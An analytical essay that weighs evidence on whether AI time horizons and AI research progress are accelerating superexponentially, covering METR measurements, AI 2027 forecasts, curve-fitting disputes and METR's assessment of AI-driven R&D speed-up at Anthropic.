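The best-known forecast that doubling times will shrink is the one Lifland and Jurkovic used for *AI 2027*, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Their two main reasons were that horizons had grown faster in 2024 than before and that each doubling should require fewer new skills than the last. For example, an AI that can manage a one-month project may need little more to manage a two-month one. They also drew on the argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon.

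The first reason concerns a single period, which one change in the growth rate would explain equally well. The second may be right, but METR's data cannot test it, because the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people about 30 hours and the argument is about projects that take weeks or months.

GPT-5 gave critics an early test of *AI 2027*'s superexponential forecast in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that the model's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter, β-redex, replied that the superexponential line on *AI 2027*'s graph reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year, and could not see a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon arriving in time. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, noted that the scenario called for a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that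 month. The best score at the time was 75%.

β-redex was right. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% horizon for the leading model was about 42 minutes, nearly six times shorter than the line. But this says less about superexponential growth than it seems to. Starting from 15 minutes in early 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the 10% rule gives about 75 minutes by the end of the year. The line on the graph was much steeper than that. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 67 minutes, so the two assumptions were still too close to tell apart. Both were too high, because the 80% horizon had in fact doubled only about every six months.

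Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a broader criticism in November. He compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI does their own employees' work. By his figures, the *AI 2027* curve gives 80% horizons more than 100 times as long as the companies' internal ones. He also put the frontier horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

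Part of this gap comes from how Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into an estimate of 26.7 hours. METR's own measurements in November reached about that length at 50% reliability. For the leading model at the end of 2025, the 80% horizon was about a seventh of the 50% horizon. Applying the same ratio to 27 hours gives roughly four hours, about 20 times OpenAI's figure.

Some of the rest may come from impossible internal tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve of typical steepness, that alone cuts the horizon to a quarter of its length.

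A constant gap is also no evidence about the shape of growth, since dividing every horizon by 20 leaves the doubling times unchanged. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or the METR trend predicts. If the slower growth continues, it will show that the trend on clean tasks does not carry over to messy ones. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's pace, so it is too early to tell.

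The *AI 2027* team has since changed how it forecasts. METR noted in January 2026 that the team's AI Futures Model is "highly sensitive" to how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. For example, going from 27 hours to 125 years of work takes about 13 doublings. If each takes 3.6 months, the total is just under four years. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is a little over two years. If each later one takes 10% more, the total is seven and a half years.

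In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They now think an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was a METR estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. They had put the chance of such a pace below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They estimate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's assumption about AI's help with research now looks too low, although its line for time horizons was too high for 2025.

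The new forecast also depends less on doubling times getting shorter. One of the group's simpler methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line and still gives 2027.

### A hyperbola fitted in the wrong units

Soon after GPT-5 came out, a blogger tried the most direct test and fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons:

H = C / (t_c − t)^k

H is the horizon, t_c is the singularity date, and k is the inverse of the scale exponent B. With k fixed at 1, this curve's squared error was about a third of the exponential's. Larger values of k fit even better.

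A reader found the blogger's mistake, which was to fit the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then measure both errors in minutes. The longest horizons dominate an error measured in minutes. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds an error of 14 minutes, which is longer than the whole horizon of any model before mid-2024. The exponential was bound to look worse because a fit to logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5.

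The reader refitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola. The exponential's total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with k at 2. Both curves had two free constants, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. The fitted exponential doubled every 4.5 months. The blogger checked the result, accepted it in full and put a correction at the top of the post. A commenter pointed out that the mistake had made the post look like evidence for something important when it was not.

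In the original fits, the error kept falling as k increased, until k was about 40. At that value B is only 0.025, and each doubling is less than 2% shorter than the one before. A hyperbola becomes an exponential as k goes to infinity, so the best-fitting hyperbola was nearly exponential.

The blogger capped k at 3 for a different reason, a belief that AIs would be able to do any cognitive task within a few months of reaching a one-month horizon. That cap decided the date:

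| k | Time saved on each doubling | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 29% | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 21% | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 16% | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 13% | 11 December 2027 |

The blogger attributed the belief about one-month horizons to Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that he had not meant to suggest it. The first three dates have passed, and the best horizon is 27 hours. The blogger noticed that the third date fell two days after the one on which von Foerster and colleagues had projected that world population would become infinite.

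In its March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 onward much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not adopt an S-curve, which levels off, because the data showed no slowdown. METR notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Hyperbolas have the same problem, because their singularity date depends mostly on the last few points.

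### Four curves that fit equally well

The most careful comparison of curve shapes is Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from early 2026. Moss estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI together, and let ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that could bend either way, or an S-curve with a ceiling. Because ability in his model matches the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

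To score a curve, Moss measured how well it predicts results when they are left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about six points on the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and by about three when he added older models. He judged the fits equally good. Their forecasts were not at all alike:

| Curve for ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
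| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes about ten and a half doublings. They take 46 months on the straight line and 25 on the quadratic. The dates are uncertain even within one curve. The 95% interval for the quadratic's last date runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Moss warns that all of his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exactly known.

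He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so the data held almost no information about it. The power law, which could have come out slower or faster than exponential, came out slightly faster. That gives some support for acceleration, but the plain exponential did about as well in the same analysis.

A tie like this was likely, because METR's data in early 2026 could not reliably show whether growth was faster than exponential. Time Horizon 1.1 began with 11 record-setting models over 32 months. If each model typically lies half a doubling from the trend, a curve that follows the 10% rule would show significant curvature only about one time in five.

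Moss did not test a straight line with a breakpoint around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although he thought it would visually fit METR's original graphs better than a single line. When he added the older models, the data had a kink that no single smooth trend fit well. In the comments, a reader with access to METR's methods guessed that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would be an exponential and a power law slightly faster than exponential. A fair comparison would have included the breakpoint, because a jump in the growth rate is the most obvious way that a slightly superexponential power law could fit by accident.

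### Errors in the human times

All of these fits take the human completion times as given. A reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026 accounted for the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons shifted far more.

An error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole graph without changing its slope, and random errors in single tasks mostly average out. The slope changes only if errors grow or shrink with task length.

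The only bias ErnestScribbler could not test is of this kind. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. The strongest AIs would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true trend would be faster.

This effect is probably modest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the error grew smoothly from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, it would change the doubling time by about 8%. It would also change the slope of the trend line without curving it, so it could not make an exponential look like a hyperbola or the reverse. Only an error that sets in at a particular length could do that, such as a bias in the estimated times of tasks above eight hours. Models have only recently reached those tasks, so such an error would bend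 only the newest part of the graph.

### What 2026 added

METR's new horizons allow one more test because they come from models that did not exist when METR published Time Horizon 1.1. The table extends each trend from METR's January 2026 estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. It uses two end dates because the best public model may have come out before METR's November report. The observed horizon is 27 hours.

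| Trend continued from Opus 4.5 | 1 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 196 days | 14 hours | 19 hours |
| Doubles every 131 days | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Next doubling takes 131 days, each later one 10% less | 26 hours | 44 hours |
| Doubles every 89 days | 48 hours | 89 hours |
| Next doubling takes 89 days, each later one 10% less | 65 hours | 163 hours |

The observed 27 hours is well above the slowest trend and within the September-to-November range of each 131-day trend. The two steep trends overshoot, and the one with shrinking doubling times overshoots most. The trend in the third row can't be ruled out, because its September value differs from the second row's by only two hours.

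The new tasks make this an imperfect test. If they lowered every AI's horizon, the horizon on the old tasks would have been longer than 27 hours. For the 89-day trend to be right, the change of tasks would have had to cut the horizon by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The January revision cut one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a factor of 1.8 is possible, but 3.3 would be larger than any cut METR has seen from a change of tasks.

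In January, Cotra estimated that the leading horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because there were hints of a faster trend. By March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were far too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original estimate, which suggests that Opus 4.6's measured horizon was partly lucky or inflated, or that the harder tasks brought the numbers down again.

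METR's fitted pace has not risen during 2026 either. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024, and predicted that it would slow. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, is the same pace, so the predicted slowdown had not happened. If each doubling since the start of the year had taken 10% less time than the one before, doublings would now take about 2.6 months, though an average over several years would show only part of that change.

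The data therefore support a faster rate since 2024 than before. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, entirely below its interval of 162 to 223 days for the period since 2019 on the old tasks, even though the longer period includes the recent models. The claim that the rate is still rising has much less support. It rests mainly on the jump in 2024, which a single change of rate explains, and on Opus 4.6's very uncertain horizon.

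The growth rate may still be rising slowly, but the rise could not yet be detected in the data. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon will reach about 590 hours by the end of 2027, compared with about 360 hours if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. That gap is less than one doubling, so to detect it METR would need several well-measured models at time horizons for which it has hardly any tasks.

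## Whether the speed-up of 2024 to 2026 feeds on itself

METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but there are too few of them to show whether the pace is still rising. Knowing why progress sped up would help. Companies may have increased their inputs (computing power, researchers and money) faster than before. They may have found a new method that raised the pace once. Or AI may now do enough of the research to speed up AI progress, and the better AI that results would speed it up further.

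Growth can stay superexponential for long only if AI speeds up AI research. Companies that keep accelerating their spending run short of chips or cash, and a new method stops adding to the pace once everyone uses it fully. This feedback makes the growth rate rise with AI's level of capability, as in hyperbolic growth.

| | Faster inputs | One new method | AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after the change | Rises and falls with spending | Steady, or fading | Keeps rising unless research gets harder equally fast |
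| When a company speeds up | When it spends faster | When it adopts the method | When its own AI becomes good at research |
| Likely effect of taking AI away from researchers | Small | Small | Progress slows |

### Epoch AI's break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Its companion analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts that acceleration at 90% and also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both analyses describe the record as two straight trends with one change of slope.

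The published scores contain seven record-setting models up to April 2024 and ten from then until November 2025. The early ones are poorly measured. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023. Yet the pre-2023 models account for most of the rise before the break, since the record rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Starting the data at GPT-4 would give a speed-up of about elevenfold instead of 1.9-fold. The 90% speed-up is therefore a rough figure, though it is hard to doubt that something sped up.

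Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the reinforcement learning (RL) used to train them, which rewards correct answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break. A break date estimated by searching for the best fit can easily be off by that much, so the gap does not refute the explanation.

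Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves was a better test because it scored each curve on later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models scored best on three of the four measures. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not targeted. This fits a gain from a new method better than a general speed-up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

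More recent scores suggest a second, smaller acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The record had been 154 a year earlier, so it rose about 20 points, compared with 15 a year since 2024. But Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points, and the last model in the series did unusually well.

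### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for this feedback inside Anthropic, where its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

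The public part of the estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those since, including unreleased models. The slope rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

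When METR added models from other companies, the ratio fell to 1.4. This lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025 and spent the next year catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious other explanation. It was less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably mattered a good deal. Hiring may be one of them. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

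Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Because of the redactions, outsiders can examine the change in slope but not the reasons for attributing it to AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

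METR listed ways it could be wrong. Non-AI factors may have contributed more than it thinks, or the earlier period may have been unusually slow, making the later pace look fast by comparison. Anthropic may also be closer to automating its research than METR thinks, in which case the acceleration is larger. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and nobody knows how well scores on clear-cut tasks carry over to other work.

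Anthropic also divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of the work Claude did. According to Globaia, which compiled the figures, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, and none of it was fully automated. The slope had already changed in October 2025, when AI was assisting with most tasks but leading almost no research. AI is therefore unlikely to have doubled the pace by itself then. If METR's 80% is right, AI must have replaced some earlier cause of the speed-up during the year. The pace would probably have risen as this happened, and a single straight line since October 2025 would hide that.

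### How the forecasters extrapolated it

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Progress comes from growing training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

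Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raised this estimate to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Lines of code per engineer have risen eightfold, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

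These steps magnify any error in the starting figure. If algorithms supplied half of past progress and AI caused the whole speed-up, labor must be 2.6 times as productive to reach 1.3 times the old pace, and 25 times as productive to reach 3 times the old pace. METR's range is therefore consistent with AI either being a useful assistant or having transformed research at Anthropic.

Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. To see why the date is so soon, suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace and the pace doubles with every two years' worth of old progress. The next two years' worth would take 8.7 months, the following two would take 4.3 months, and total progress would become infinite after about 17 months. If the pace instead doubles with every three years' worth, total progress would become infinite after about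 26 months. If the pace stays at twice the old one, there would be only two years' worth of progress in 2027.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published a new date of 2027 for an automated researcher, also based on METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues raised METR's factor of 2 to the power of its 80% figure and got a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). They had put the chance of that pace below 4% even in their most aggressive August forecast. They now estimate a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

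The group's forecasts changed a lot in a short time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened their forecasts only slightly.

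One of Lifland and colleagues' methods keeps only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these reach the automated researcher by February 2027. This filter selects the few histories with unusually strong AI assistance. Because it counts only the speed-up due to AI, it cannot select a history in which something else caused the speed-up. If METR's 80% figure is too high, the filtered forecast will be too early. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later. Their simpler methods, which leave out further speed-up from automation, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They warn that the modeling may contain errors but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

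### Two companies, one speed-up each

After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offered the best alternative to feedback as an explanation, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break in trend that year, but the slope of their trend roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. If AI were accelerating its own development, the frontier should have sped up twice and be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

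The rise in the frontier record from 154 to 174 fits this fairly well. It implies a second acceleration of about 1.3 times, far short of another doubling. METR's figure for all companies is similar, at 1.4. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the company's slope changed. The explanation therefore holds only if there was a delay between having the method and using it on a large scale.

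RL could raise the pace for only a few years. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, and the share spent on RL rises from 1% to 50% in two years. RL compute then grows about 35-fold a year over those two years, but only fivefold a year once the share stops rising. *METR Time Horizons* based its forecast of a slowdown on this argument. dprkay thinks the share is probably already very high, so the slowdown should appear soon if the argument is right.

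A single larger model could also account for part of Anthropic's gain. Mythos Preview, reportedly the first of a larger tier of models, scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may be temporary if the model's training compute was above Anthropic's trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the pace of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

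dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope, and the data fitted well with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. These are still large accelerations, but dprkay notes that the error bars are very wide, and that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of them. If so, they add little independent evidence.

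### Messy work inside the companies

METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks, but much of research is not well specified. For the same models at 80% success, Naam found that the horizon extrapolated from METR's data and the ECI was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He argues that benchmarks end up with clean tasks because their designers need tasks that a program can grade.

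A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured, AI would do as well on messy work as it does on clean tasks after a lag of about 18 months. That would delay feedback but not prevent it. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. If it keeps widening, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate how much AI can contribute to research.

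His comparison uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparable records, and it may be well ahead. AI can also speed up research by writing the code for experiments that people design, even if it can't finish messy tasks alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

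### Research that gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that growth in AI would have to overcome steadily falling research productivity. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance on particular tasks.

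A version of the growth equation shows what his objection requires. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the research labor available, and let c be a constant. Then

growth rate of A = c·L^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra labor helps and β how quickly research gets harder. If AI supplies the labor, and that labor rises as the power m of A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β). The scale exponent is therefore

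B = λ·m − β

Growth is hyperbolic if AI's labor increases fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, exponential if the two balance, and slowing if difficulty wins.

Chips are a less discouraging precedent than the 18-fold figure suggests. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so β was about a fifth of λ. If AI research is similar, the speed-up feeds on itself whenever m is above 0.2. But nobody has shown that AI research is similar, and λ may be small if researchers mostly wait for experiments to run. Thorstad's evidence suggests that a singularity is harder to reach, but it does not settle the sign of B.

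Feedback can also exist without making growth superexponential. Cotra notes that AI's help must keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace, because each improvement takes more work than the last. A steady slope of 29 points a year could therefore mean that feedback exists but is only strong enough to offset the extra work.

### What 2027 could show

Based on its interval alone, METR's break is about four standard errors from no change. If the errors are independent, that would pass even the stricter threshold for a break date chosen after looking at the data. The more serious weakness is that some ways of analyzing the same scores gave a ratio of only 1.1. All the data after the break also come from one company and cover about one year.

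A year of data cannot show whether the slope is still rising. Suppose Anthropic produces one scored model a month, each typically 2 points from the trend, and the slope rose from 22 points a year in October 2025 to 36 in October 2026. The average is the 29 that METR measured. Using the earlier formula for detecting a bend, with the slope continuing to rise at the same rate, the chance of a significant result is:

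| Data up to | Slope by then (points a year) | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 36 | 15% |
| April 2027 | 43 | 70% |
| October 2027 | 50 | over 99% |

Data from 2027 should therefore be enough to tell whether the speed-up is fading, holding or growing. A gain of about 15 AECI points that year would mean the speed-up was temporary. A gain of about 30 would mean the faster pace had held, which fits either a lasting one-time improvement or feedback that only offsets harder research. In the AI Futures Project's model, a strong feedback loop produces four to five years of progress at the old pace in 2027, or 60 to 75 points.

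If the benchmarks saturate, Anthropic will have to replace them, and the change could make the trend look steeper or flatter. A steeper slope would also be weak evidence of feedback if training compute or hiring accelerated at the same time. OpenAI and Google are useful comparisons because both use AI heavily in their own research. If both accelerated again without faster growth in inputs or a new training method, it would be hard to explain this as Anthropic catching up.

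A company could also test the mechanism directly by randomly assigning some research teams to use year-old models for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams. If AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, the teams using older models should fall well behind.
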